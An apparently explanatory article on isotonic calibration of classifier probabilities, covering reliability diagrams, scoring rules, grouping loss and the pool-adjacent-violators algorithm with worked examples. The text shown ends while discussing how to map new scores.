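# Isotonic calibration of classifiers, and cross-fitting: how they improve estimates built on predicted probabilities

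## What it means for predicted probabilities to be calibrated

Isotonic calibration corrects a classifier's predicted probabilities. An analyst compares the predictions with known outcomes and fits a correction in which the corrected probability never falls as the original rises. Cross-fitting splits the data so that the correction is fitted only to predictions for cases that weren't used to train the classifier. The two are often used together when the probabilities are needed to estimate something else, such as the prevalence of a disease or the effect of a treatment.

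A probabilistic classifier takes the recorded features of a case (the words of an email, say, or a patient's age and blood tests) and returns a number for how likely the case is to belong to some class, such as spam or patients with diabetes. Cases in that class are called positive and have the label Y = 1, and the rest are negative, with Y = 0. The number is called the score, written s. It usually lies between 0 and 1 but is not necessarily a good probability. Classifiers learn from a labelled sample, in which each case's features and true class are recorded. A flexible classifier can overfit, which means it fits chance patterns in that sample as well as real ones. Its scores are then very good on the training cases and much worse on new ones.

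Scores are calibrated when, among all the cases with a given score, the share of positives equals that score. In symbols,

E[Y | s] = s,

where the left side is the average of Y among cases with score s. Since Y is only ever 0 or 1, that average is just the share of positives. Take 100 cases that all score 0.3. If the scores are calibrated, about 30 of the 100 should be positive. The "about" allows for sampling luck, and anything from 25 to 35 would be unremarkable.

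The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) reprints a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast chance of rain was between 40 and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were slightly too low. It rained on 7 of the 31 occasions when the forecast was 20 to 29%, or 23% of the time, which is within the forecast range. Calibration is a property of such groups, so one dry day after an 80% forecast doesn't show that the forecasts are poorly calibrated. Rain on only half the days in a long run of 80% forecasts would be strong evidence that they are.

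A reliability diagram shows this kind of table as a plot. The analyst sorts the cases into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and plots one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of positives on the vertical. Calibrated scores give points near the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too low. Wide bins hide detail, but narrow ones leave too few cases to measure a share, as in the 1920 table, where the bin for 80 to 89% holds a single forecast.

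### Ranking is a different skill

A classifier can rank cases almost correctly and still give badly wrong probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Medical researchers also call it the c-statistic, and according to *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, it was their main measure of prognostic models for many years. That helps explain how a model with a good reputation can give poor probabilities, since the AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases.

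Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to 100 cases, of which 80 are positive, and 0.2 to another 100, of which 20 are positive. These scores are calibrated. A random positive scores higher than a random negative 64% of the time and ties with it 32% of the time, so the AUC is 0.80. Halving every score keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.80, but the scores are no longer calibrated. The group that is 80% positive now has a score of 0.4, and the mean score has dropped to 0.25, although half the cases are positive.

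A forecast can also be calibrated but nearly useless. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2024) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster there who predicts a 50% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

Two common measures respond to both kinds of failure. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, the average of (s − Y)². (Some authors sum it over both classes, which doubles it.) Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier assigned to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for each. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. On the 200 cases they come out like this:

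| Scores | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Halved, 0.4 and 0.1 | No | 0.80 | 0.245 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 for every case | Yes | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Halving the scores has removed almost all of the classifier's advantage over a constant guess, at least for anyone who uses the halved scores as probabilities without adjusting them.

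The Brier score splits exactly into two parts, which Silva Filho and colleagues call calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the mean squared gap between each score and the true share of positives at that score. For the halved scores it is 0.085. Refinement loss, here 0.160, arises because positives and negatives share the same scores, and replacing each score with another value cannot remove it. The constant guess has no calibration loss and a refinement loss of 0.250. A lower Brier score therefore does not prove better calibration, as *Probability calibration*, in the user guide of the scikit-learn software library, states explicitly. A model with more informative features can have a lower Brier score than another model and still be worse calibrated.

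Log loss divides in the same way but penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. A single score of exactly 0 for a case that turns out positive makes the average loss infinite.

Many papers also report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between score and observed share across the bins of a reliability diagram, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. ECE measures only calibration, so a constant guess at the overall rate has an ECE of zero. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 classifiers on real tabular data, and a baseline that ignored the features had the best average rank on a metric closely related to ECE.

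### Why common classifiers miss

Learning methods distort probabilities in different but fairly predictable ways. The standard account, *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), compares ten kinds of classifier on eight problems, with 4,000 training cases for each. Boosted trees (many decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it) and support vector machines (which separate the classes with the widest-margin boundary) pushed scores toward the middle, so cases that were almost certainly positive got scores well below 1. This makes an S-shaped curve on a reliability diagram, which appeared for boosted trees on seven of the eight problems. These methods concentrate on the hard cases near the boundary and gain little from pushing the easy ones further out.

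Naive Bayes errs the other way, toward 0 and 1. It treats features as independent within each class, and real features seldom are. Suppose one word in an email raises the odds of spam from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If a second word nearly always accompanies the first, it adds almost no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 again, giving 16 to 1, or 0.94. With dozens of overlapping features, most scores end up close to 0 or 1.

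Random forests, which average the outputs of many varied decision trees, also squeeze predicted probabilities toward the middle, but more mildly. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana explain this with a case whose true probability is 0. The average can reach 0 only if every tree returns 0, and noise among the trees can only raise it.

Some of these findings are out of date. The small neural networks of 2005 were well calibrated without correction, but later work found deep networks to be miscalibrated, which Berta, Bach and Jordan attribute to overfitting. Boosted trees, by contrast, have become better calibrated. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a basic neural network had the worst log loss before any correction, and tended to do worse than a baseline that used no features. But CatBoost, a current boosted-tree program, ranked ahead of its own recalibrated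 versions, although those versions had less training data because the correction used some of the labels. The loss function may partly explain the change in boosted trees. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* examined AdaBoost, an early form of boosting that minimises an exponential loss, and found that switching to log loss worked well with very small trees but poorly with full-sized ones. A reliability diagram on fresh cases is therefore a better guide to calibration than the name of the method, which is at best a hint.

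### Where the error ends up

Miscalibration matters when the probabilities are used to compute another quantity, called a downstream estimate, or to make a decision that depends on their size. It does no harm when they are used only to rank cases.

The simplest estimate built on predicted probabilities is their average. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are positive, but the mean score is 0.35. Adding up the scores gives an estimate of 350 positives. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because the predictions stand in for the true values. A larger sample would still give a rate of 35%, with a deceptively small margin of error. If the scores are calibrated, the mean score equals the true rate, which follows from averaging both sides of E[Y | s] = s over all cases. But the two can also be equal when scores are too high for some cases and too low for others, which is why clinical researchers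 have a separate name for this agreement, "calibration-in-the-large", as *Perioperative risk scores* explains.

Deciding whether an action's expected benefit exceeds its cost requires the probability itself. *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) works through such a case with records from a charity. Each letter to a past donor cost $0.68, so a letter was worth sending if the probability of a gift times its expected size exceeded $0.68. The probability had to be above 4.5% for someone likely to give $15, and above 13.6% for someone likely to give $5. Because the threshold varies from person to person, a good ranking with one well-chosen cut-off is not enough to decide who should get a letter.

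Naive Bayes ranked the donors well, yet mailing according to its raw scores earned $9,531 on the test records, less than the $10,560 from mailing everybody. Zadrozny and Elkan then sorted the training cases by score into ten equal bins and replaced each score with the share of actual donors in its bin. Profit rose to $14,642. Binning discards the order within each bin, so it cannot have improved the ranking, and the whole gain of about $5,100 came from better probability estimates. This was one split of one dataset, though the same correction cut the squared error by a fifth on a second dataset. The experiment also shows how much overfitting can inflate profit on the training records. An average of 100 decision trees earned $48,639 on those records but $10,190 on a test set of almost the same size.

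Other calculations use the probability to set a weight, usually its inverse. Studies of treatment effects often weight each treated patient by one over the propensity score, the probability that a patient with those characteristics receives the treatment. If the true probability is 0.05, the weight should be 20. A score of 0.02 raises it to 50, so the patient counts two and a half times as much as they should. At a true probability of 0.50, underestimating by the same three percentage points raises the weight only from 2 to about 2.13. Small errors in low propensity scores can therefore dominate the estimate while barely changing the Brier score.

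### Origins of the method

The mathematics of isotonic calibration predates its use with classifiers. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, considered a series of success rates whose true values must fall in a known order, as in tests of a drug at increasing doses. When neighbouring observed rates broke the order, they merged the two groups, and they proved that repeating this step yields the maximum likelihood estimates, the ordered probabilities that make the data most probable. Zadrozny and Elkan's 2001 binning method did not enforce such an order, and someone had to choose the number of bins beforehand. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, proposed a calibration method for any classifier that ranks its cases, and Berta, Bach and Jordan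 date the use of isotonic regression for calibration to that paper. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting non-decreasing function, which the 1955 merging procedure computes. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested the method across many kinds of classifier in their 2005 comparison. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, describes it as "arguably the most widely adopted nonparametric calibration technique". "Nonparametric" means that the analyst assumes no particular formula for the curve.

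## What a monotone correction fixes and what it leaves alone

Calibration concerns the share of positives among cases with the same score s, but many users want the probability for one particular case. That case's true probability, p, is the share of positives among all cases with exactly the same features. A correction that depends only on s can remove some of the gap between s and p, but not all of it.

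Let m(s) = E[p | s], the average true probability among cases with score s. Adding and subtracting m(s) gives

s − p = (s − m(s)) + (m(s) − p).

Now square both sides and average over all cases. Among cases with any one score, s − m(s) is a fixed number and m(s) − p averages to zero, so the product of the two brackets averages to zero as well. What remains is

E(s − p)² = E(s − E[p | s])² + E Var(p | s).

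*Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues, 2025) applies this split to propensity scores. One term, E(s − E[p | s])², is the same calibration loss that appears in the Brier score. The other, E Var(p | s), measures how much true probabilities vary among cases with the same score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this second term the grouping loss.

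In the earlier example, the halved scores were 0.4 for a group that is 80% positive and 0.1 for a group that is 20% positive. Suppose that p is 0.9 for half of the first group and 0.7 for the other half, and that the second group is split evenly between 0.3 and 0.1. The calibration loss is still 0.085 and the grouping loss is 0.010, so the mean squared error is 0.095. Changing 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2 removes all of the calibration loss. The grouping loss remains because cases in the same group have the same score, and any function of the score gives them the same value.

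The same algebra identifies the ideal map. For any function g,

E(g(s) − p)² = E(g(s) − m(s))² + E Var(p | s).

The choice of g affects only E(g(s) − m(s))², which is zero when g = m. Nobody observes p, but Y averages to p among cases with the same features, and the score is a function of those features, so E[p | s] = E[Y | s]. An analyst can therefore estimate the ideal map m from ordinary labels.

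Calibrated scores are also enough for making the best decisions the score allows. Suppose each false positive incurs a loss *a* and each false negative a loss *b*. Someone who knew *p* would act whenever *p* was at least *a*/(*a* + *b*). *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (Gao, Parameswaran and Peng, 2015) proves that someone who has only a calibrated score does best by applying the same threshold to it.

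The grouping loss can be large even when calibration is nearly perfect. Gao and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial documents with known probabilities of belonging to a topic, and fitted a logistic regression. Over every range of scores, the predicted and actual numbers of positives differed by less than 1% of all documents. Yet the average distance between a document's score and its true probability was 0.127, compared with 0.202 for predicting the base rate for every document.

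With real data the distance is much harder to measure. Gao and colleagues prove that if the same combination of features almost never occurs twice in a sample, no test on that sample can certify that the scores are close to p. The labels look the same whether every case has a 70% chance of being positive or 70% of the cases are certain positives and the rest certain negatives. Perez-Lebel and colleagues can still put a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing cases with similar scores by their features and comparing the rates of positives. If cases scored 0.7 have a rate of 0.6 in one half and 0.8 in the other, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01. They found grouping loss in widely used vision and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data.

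Since recalibration can remove only the calibration loss, it should help most where that loss is large. Gao and colleagues applied isotonic calibration to five classifiers, using 2,000 held-out cases. The cost of the resulting decisions fell by about 20% for support vector machines and 12% for boosted trees, which had been poorly calibrated. It fell by 3 to 5% for naive Bayes and random forests and hardly at all for logistic regression. They used only two datasets, so the order of the classifiers is more informative than the percentages.

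### Why the map may not fall

The ideal map E[Y | s] could have any shape, but an analyst who allows every shape will overfit. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) points out that if every case has a different score, the map that fits the labels perfectly returns each case's label, 0 or 1. A calibration method therefore needs an assumption that connects neighbouring scores, and isotonic calibration assumes that a higher score never means a lower probability.

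One reason to accept this is that the order of the cases is often the most reliable part of a classifier's output. Isotonic regression uses the scores only to order the cases, as Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) observe in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*. The scores need not lie between 0 and 1, and doubling them or taking their logarithms would not change the fitted values.

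Reversals are also hard to believe. If it rains less often after 40% forecasts than after 30% forecasts, the cause is usually bad luck in a small sample rather than a real reversal. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that practitioners routinely dismiss such dips as artifacts. Ruling out dips in advance leaves far fewer possible curves, which makes the estimate more stable. They show this with a summer of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Reliability diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different, and the ten-bin version had a sharp spike near 0.25. The isotonic curve had no spike and required no choice of bins.

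The assumption requires only that the outcome rate rise with the score, not with any particular feature. For instance, a disease may be common among both very thin and very heavy patients, and its rate will still rise with the score if the classifier gives both groups high scores. Klaassen and colleagues add that the preliminary score needs to be monotone only "on average", since cases with different features can share a score.

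Isotonic regression chooses the non-decreasing map with the lowest squared error on the fitting data. Leaving every score unchanged is one such map, so the fitted map cannot increase squared error on those data. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) concludes from the same fact that isotonic regression does not harm the original predictor, even when the true relation is not monotone. On new cases, however, sampling error in the map can outweigh the gain. When Menon and colleagues applied isotonic regression after logistic regression on 8,668 hospital records, mean squared error on test cases rose slightly, from 0.0458 to 0.0461. On a text-classification task, it fell from 0.0579 to 0.0423. They suspect that most of the error in the hospital data came from poor ranking, which a monotone map cannot repair.

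### Order, ties and the ROC curve

Isotonic calibration never reverses the order of two cases, but it can tie them. The fitted map is a step function, and the value of each step is the share of positives among the fitting cases on it. Dimitriadis and colleagues fitted such a map to 86 rain forecasts for Niamey from a leading European weather model. All forecasts from 17% to 38% became 12.5%, and all those from 40% to 81% became 48.1%. Anyone looking for the days most likely to be wet could no longer tell a 40% forecast from an 81% one. The remedy is to use the original scores for sorting, or at least for breaking ties, and the corrected values as probabilities.

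The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose area is the AUC, shows the effect of the ties. For each threshold, it plots the share of positives that score above the threshold against the share of negatives that do. The curve has a dent wherever a range of scores contains relatively more positives than the range just above it. Cases tied at one value add a single straight segment to the curve, so merging the two out-of-order ranges fills in the dent between them. The curve's convex hull bridges each dent with a straight line in the same way. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that isotonic calibration is equivalent to taking this hull. Berta and colleagues later formally proved that, on the fitting data, the ROC curve of the corrected scores is exactly the convex hull of the original curve.

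Kull and colleagues explain that the slope of each segment gives the corrected probability. Suppose 40% of all positives and 10% of all negatives fall on one step. The slope is 4, so if the two classes are equally common, the odds of a positive on that step are 4 to 1, and the corrected probability is 0.8.

The convex hull of the ROC curve never lies below the original curve, so isotonic calibration cannot lower the AUC on the fitting data, and it raises the AUC whenever the curve had a dent. That rise is weak evidence of better ranking, because the map was fitted to the same labels and some dents are due to chance. On new cases, tying the scores within a step lowers the AUC if their original order carried real information and raises it if that order was truly wrong.

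Good ranking also limits how much error is left after calibration. Menon and colleagues prove that if a classifier ranks cases perfectly by their true probabilities, its calibrated scores equal those probabilities, so the grouping loss is zero. A constant prediction at the base rate, like the daily 50% rain forecast, doesn't rank cases at all, so all the variation in the true probabilities becomes grouping loss.

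### Averages that come out right

Many downstream estimates need correct averages more than they need p for each case. If the scores are calibrated, then

E[h(s)(Y − s)] = 0

for every function h for which the average exists. Among cases with the same score, h(s) is a constant and Y − s averages to zero, so their product does too.

Setting h(s) = 1 in the identity gives the earlier result about the mean score. Setting h(s) = 1 for scores between 0.2 and 0.3, and 0 elsewhere, makes the expected number of positives correct within that range. Gao and colleagues define calibration by requiring correct totals over every range of scores. With h(s) = 1/s, the identity becomes E[Y/s] = 1, so if each positive case is weighted by 1/s, the weighted count of positives equals the total number of cases on average. Inverse propensity weighting relies on this. Conversely, scores that satisfy the identity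 for every h must be calibrated, because setting h(s) = E[Y | s] − s gives E(E[Y | s] − s)² = 0.

An isotonic fit satisfies the sample version exactly on the data used to fit it, because each step equals the share of positives among the cases on that step. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* describes these conditions as equivalent to perfect empirical calibration. However, h has to be a function of the corrected value, because a function of the original score could select only the upper half of a step, where the share of positives may differ from the step's average. On new cases the identity holds only approximately, and more closely when the fitted map is closer to the ideal one.

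### Groups that share a score

Suppose a classifier gives everyone a score of 0.5. Everyone in group A has a true probability of 0.8 of being positive, and everyone in group B, which is equally large, has a true probability of 0.2. Half of all cases are positive, so the score is calibrated and its mean is correct, but it is 0.3 too low for everyone in A and 0.3 too high for everyone in B. The calibration loss is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.09.

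No map of the score can fix this, because everyone has the same score and so both groups would still get the same prediction. Moving that prediction away from 0.5 would also make the overall average wrong. The identity doesn't rule out these group errors either, because h can depend on s but not on group membership. In a population with a larger share of group A, the overall average would be wrong even at 0.5.

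Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a medical example. Among patients given a 60% risk of cancer by a calibrated classifier, there could be one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. A doctor who took 60% as each patient's own risk would have an estimate much too low for the first subgroup and much too high for the second.

The repair requires information beyond the score. An analyst can add the missing feature to the classifier, or fit a separate map for each group if each has enough labels. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also point to multicalibration, which requires calibration within every subgroup that an algorithm can efficiently identify. All three approaches require the data to include the feature that distinguishes the groups.

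### When higher scores mean lower rates

The true map from scores to rates sometimes falls as the score rises. Suppose a fraud classifier gives low, middling and high scores to a third of transactions each, and the true fraud rates are 20%, 60% and 40%. The top rate might be below the middle one because clerical errors produce many of the highest scores. Isotonic regression will not recover these rates, even with more labels. Guyader, Hengartner and colleagues (2013) prove in *Iterative Isotonic Regression* that, when the noise is bounded, isotonic regression converges to the non-decreasing function closest to the true map in mean squared distance. In this example, that function gives rates of 20%, 50% and 50%.

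The corrected values are still calibrated, since exactly half of the transactions given 50% are fraudulent, and their mean is the true rate of 40%. But the values are 10 points too low for the middle third and 10 points too high for the top third. This resembles the failure with groups A and B, except that here the original score separates the middle and top thirds, so a map that was allowed to decrease as the score rises could have corrected both.

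Siburg (2026) proves in *The monotone part of Chatterjee's rank correlation* that this kind of projection always preserves the mean and splits the variation exactly into a part it keeps and a part it loses. The proof is for non-increasing functions, but reversing the order of the scores gives the non-decreasing case. The three fraud rates have a variance of 0.0267, of which the monotone map keeps 0.0200 and loses 0.0067. The squared error of the isotonic limit is therefore the grouping loss, E Var(p | s), plus 0.0067.

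*Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019) reports that isotonic regression is robust to small departures from monotonicity but can have an arbitrarily large error when the departure is large. For probabilities the loss is bounded. A constant function is non-decreasing, so the loss can never exceed the variance of E[Y | s], which is at most 0.25 because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If the score ranks cases backwards throughout, the fit converges to a constant, the base rate. Reversing the sign of the score and refitting would work better.

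Violations of monotonicity appear as horizontal segments in an isotonic reliability diagram, according to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021). Sampling noise also produces horizontal segments, so a segment alone is weak evidence of a violation. A simple check is to split a long segment in two by the original score and compare the rates in each part, preferably on labels not used in the fit. With 200 labels in each of the middle and top thirds of the fraud example, the gap between 60% and 40% would be about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

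## How the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm fits the map

To fit an isotonic map, an analyst needs n labelled cases, ideally ones that played no part in training the classifier. Number them from the lowest score to the highest, so that case i has score s_i and label y_i. The isotonic regression problem is to find the function f that minimises

Σ (y_i − f(s_i))²

among all functions that never fall as the score rises. The sum depends only on the values of f at the observed scores, so the search is really for n numbers f_1 ≤ f_2 ≤ … ≤ f_n. Without the inequalities, the fit would simply return the labels. With them there is still a single best answer, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) finds it.

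Ayer, Brunk and colleagues published the PAV merging procedure in 1955. De Leeuw, Hornik and Mair (2009) recount in *Isotone Optimization in R* that Constance van Eeden was finishing a more general treatment in Amsterdam when the American papers appeared.

### The steps

1. Sort the cases by score.
2. Treat each case as a block of its own, with its label as the block's value.
3. Find two neighbouring blocks that are out of order, meaning that the block with the lower scores has the higher value.
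4. Merge them into one block, whose value is the mean label of all the cases in it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no neighbours are out of order. The fitted value of each case is the value of its block.

If the two blocks have n_A and n_B cases and values m_A and m_B, the merged block's value is the weighted mean (n_A m_A + n_B m_B)/(n_A + n_B).

Take ten cases, five of them positive. The table shows their values at the start and after each merge.

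| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (start) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First merge | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second merge | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third merge | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From the left, the first pair out of order is the positive case at 0.30 and the negative one at 0.40, so they merge and get the value 1/2. That is still higher than the 0 at 0.50, so this case joins the block and the value becomes (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 0)/3 = 1/3. The positive at 0.60 and the negative at 0.70 are also out of order, so they merge and get the value 1/2. The values now never fall from left to right, so the algorithm stops. Neighbouring blocks with equal values, such as the two zeros at the left, count as one block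 from here on, which leaves four blocks.

Here is how the fitted values compare with the raw scores on the same ten cases:

| | Raw scores | Fitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (the true rate is 0.5) | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.117 |
| Log loss | 0.483 | 0.330 |
| AUC, ties counted half | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Errors when 0.5 or more means "positive" | 3 | 2 |

The raw scores ranked 21 of the 25 positive-negative pairs correctly and 4 incorrectly. The fit turned 3 of those 4 into ties, which count for half a point each, and raised the total from 21 to 22.5.

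All of these gains were measured on the ten cases whose labels determined the map, so they are very weak evidence of improvement on new cases. On the fitting data, an isotonic fit can never make the squared error or the AUC worse. Gao and colleagues prove that the loss from decisions on the fitting data cannot rise either, however false positives and false negatives are weighted. Even if the labels had been coin flips, the fitted values would almost certainly have looked better than the scores.

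In the ten-case example, no merge created a new violation with the block to its left, but merges often do. Busing (2022), in *Monotone Regression*, works through the values 8, 4, 8, 2, 2, 0, 8. The first two merge to 6, and the next two merge to 5. Because 6 comes before 5, these blocks must also merge, to 5.5. The next values, 2 and 0, are each lower than the block before them, so they join it in turn, and the final answer is six 4s and an 8. The violators can merge in any order without changing the result.

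### Why merging gives the best fit

The best constant within a block is the mean, because it minimises the sum of squared distances to the block's values. Geyer (2025), in *Stat 8054 Lecture Notes*, uses running sums of the residuals to prove that PAV also finds the right blocks. The residual of case i is r_i = y_i − f_i, and the sum of the first k residuals is R_k = r_1 + … + r_k.

R_k is zero at the end of every block, since the residuals around a mean add up to zero. It is also never negative. At the start each case is its own block, so every residual is zero. Merging two out-of-order blocks lowers the value of the lower-scored block, which raises its residuals, and raises the value of the higher-scored block, which lowers its residuals by the same total. Because the lower-scored cases come first in the sum, the merge raises every running sum in the merged block except the last, which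 stays at zero. In the block of 1/3s, for instance, the labels are 1, 0, 0 and the running sums are 2/3, 1/3, 0.

Now let g_1 ≤ g_2 ≤ … ≤ g_n be any other non-decreasing values. Since R_n = 0, rearranging the terms gives

Σ r_i g_i = −Σ R_k (g_{k+1} − g_k) ≤ 0,

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. The inequality holds because neither R_k nor the increase in g is ever negative. For the fitted values themselves the sum is exactly zero, because f changes only between blocks, where R_k = 0. Expanding the square,

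Σ (y_i − g_i)² = Σ (y_i − f_i)² + Σ (f_i − g_i)² − 2 Σ r_i g_i.

Neither of the last two terms can reduce the total, so the squared error of g exceeds that of f by at least Σ (f_i − g_i)². The PAV fit therefore has a lower squared error than any other set of non-decreasing values.

The running sums can also be shown on a graph of the number of positives so far against the number of cases so far, with the cases taken in order of score. For the ten cases, the path starts at (0, 0) and ends at (10, 5). A string pulled tight beneath the path never rises above it, and the string's slope never decreases. The string touches the path and changes slope at (2, 0), (5, 1) and (7, 2). Its slopes are 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which are the fitted values. The gap between the path and the string after k cases is R_k. Berta and colleagues use this picture to prove their result about the ROC curve, because a linear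 change of axes turns the path into the ROC curve and the string into its convex hull.

The fit that minimises squared error also minimises every other Bregman loss, a broad family of losses for which the mean is the best constant, according to the documentation of SciPy's *isotonic_regression* function. Log loss belongs to this family, so an analyst does not have to choose between the Brier score and log loss before fitting. Absolute error does not belong to it. As de Leeuw and colleagues explain, minimising absolute error leads to medians, and the median of a set of 0s and 1s is normally the more common label.

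### Ties, weights and running time

Cases with the same score must get the same fitted value, and the simplest way to ensure this is to combine them before the first merge. Geyer replaces them with a single entry whose value is their mean label and whose weight is the number of cases. If a model rates cases in whole numbers from 1 to 10, the algorithm therefore starts with at most ten blocks, however many labelled cases there are.

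Some versions of isotonic regression treat ties differently. De Leeuw and colleagues describe a looser rule, which they say is the most common in practice, that lets tied cases have different fitted values as long as these follow the order of the labels. Using this rule for calibration would be a serious mistake. If ten cases all scored 0.5 and five were positive, it would fit 0 to the negatives and 1 to the positives, but a map from scores to probabilities can give only one probability for a score of 0.5. scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression* gives tied cases a common value. SciPy's function accepts labels and weights but no scores, so users have to sort the cases and combine the ties themselves.

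Cases can also have unequal weights. The problem is then to minimise Σ w_i (y_i − f(s_i))², and the value of a block, as *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) writes it, is

Σ w_j y_j / Σ w_j,

with both sums over the cases in the block. A weight of 2 has the same effect as a second copy of the case. Doubling the weight of the positive at 0.30 would raise the fitted value of its block from 1/3 to 2/4, the same as the block above. Weights are useful when the labelled sample is unrepresentative in a known way. If a bank labels every transaction it flags but only a random tenth of the rest, each unflagged transaction in the sample stands for ten and should have a weight of 10.

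The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the number of cases, n. Each merge removes one block, so there are at most n − 1 merges, and a program that stores only the total and weight of each block can do each merge in a few operations. Sorting the cases takes longer, in proportion to n log n, and *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) points out that sorting therefore determines the running time of the whole calibration.

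An implementation can lose this advantage by rewriting the fitted value of every case after each merge, which can make its running time grow with n². Five of the fifteen implementations in Busing's comparison do this. According to SciPy's documentation, its version fits 1,000 values in about 200 microseconds, while a general-purpose optimiser takes about 4 seconds on the same problem. Geyer notes that rounding errors can cause a wrong decision about a merge only when the two blocks have almost equal values, and then the decision hardly matters.

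### What holds exactly on the fitting data

Calibrated scores satisfy E[h(s)(Y − s)] = 0, and an isotonic fit satisfies the sample version exactly on its fitting data. The proof takes one line, since any function h of the fitted value is constant within a block and comes outside the sum:

Σ h(f_i)(y_i − f_i) = Σ_B h(f_B) Σ_{i in B} (y_i − f_B) = 0,

where B runs over the blocks and f_B is the value of block B. The inner sum is zero because f_B is the mean of the labels in it. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, use this short argument to show that an isotonic fit is fully calibrated on its own data. In the ten-case example, the residuals are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 in one block, 1/2 and −1/2 in another, and zero everywhere else.

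Setting h = 1 shows that the fitted values have the same mean as the labels, which is why the mean in the example moved from 0.545 to exactly 0.5. With case weights, the weighted means are equal instead.

Each fitted value is the share of positives in its block, so the calibration error on the fitting data is zero. The expected calibration error is also zero, wherever the bin edges fall, because each bin contains whole blocks.

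The identity also means that no further transformation of the fitted values, even one that is allowed to decrease, can lower the squared error on these data, because each group of cases with the same fitted value already has the constant that minimizes its squared error. So running PAV again on its own output changes nothing.

These properties don't depend on the map being monotone. Berta and colleagues note that their proof of zero calibration error works for any binning that replaces each case's score with the mean label of its bin. The ten-bin correction that Zadrozny and Elkan applied to the charity data has the same properties, and so does a map with one bin per case, which returns the labels themselves. Zero calibration error on the fitting data is therefore no evidence of calibration on new cases.

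Monotonicity matters because it limits how finely the data can divide the scores. Isotonic calibration is a form of binning that uses the labels to set the bin edges, but it can add an edge only where doing so lets the fitted values rise. Berta and colleagues tested this limit using a logistic regression on forest cover data. They compared an isotonic fit, built up one split at a time, with a binning method that had no monotonicity constraint. As the number of bins grew, the unconstrained method overfitted and its log loss on test cases got worse. The isotonic fit ran out of permissible splits at about the point where its test log loss was lowest. The test used only one dataset, so it illustrates how the constraint works but is weak evidence of how much it helps in general.

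### New scores and the ends of the range

PAV gives values only at the scores of the fitting cases, but the map is meant to correct other scores. A new score inside a block gets that block's value. For a score in the gap between two blocks, the analyst has to choose a rule. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana treat the map as a step function, which jumps from one block's value to the next. Van der Laan and van der Laan instead draw a straight line across the gap. The *Isotonic regression* page of scikit-learn's user guide describes the same approach.

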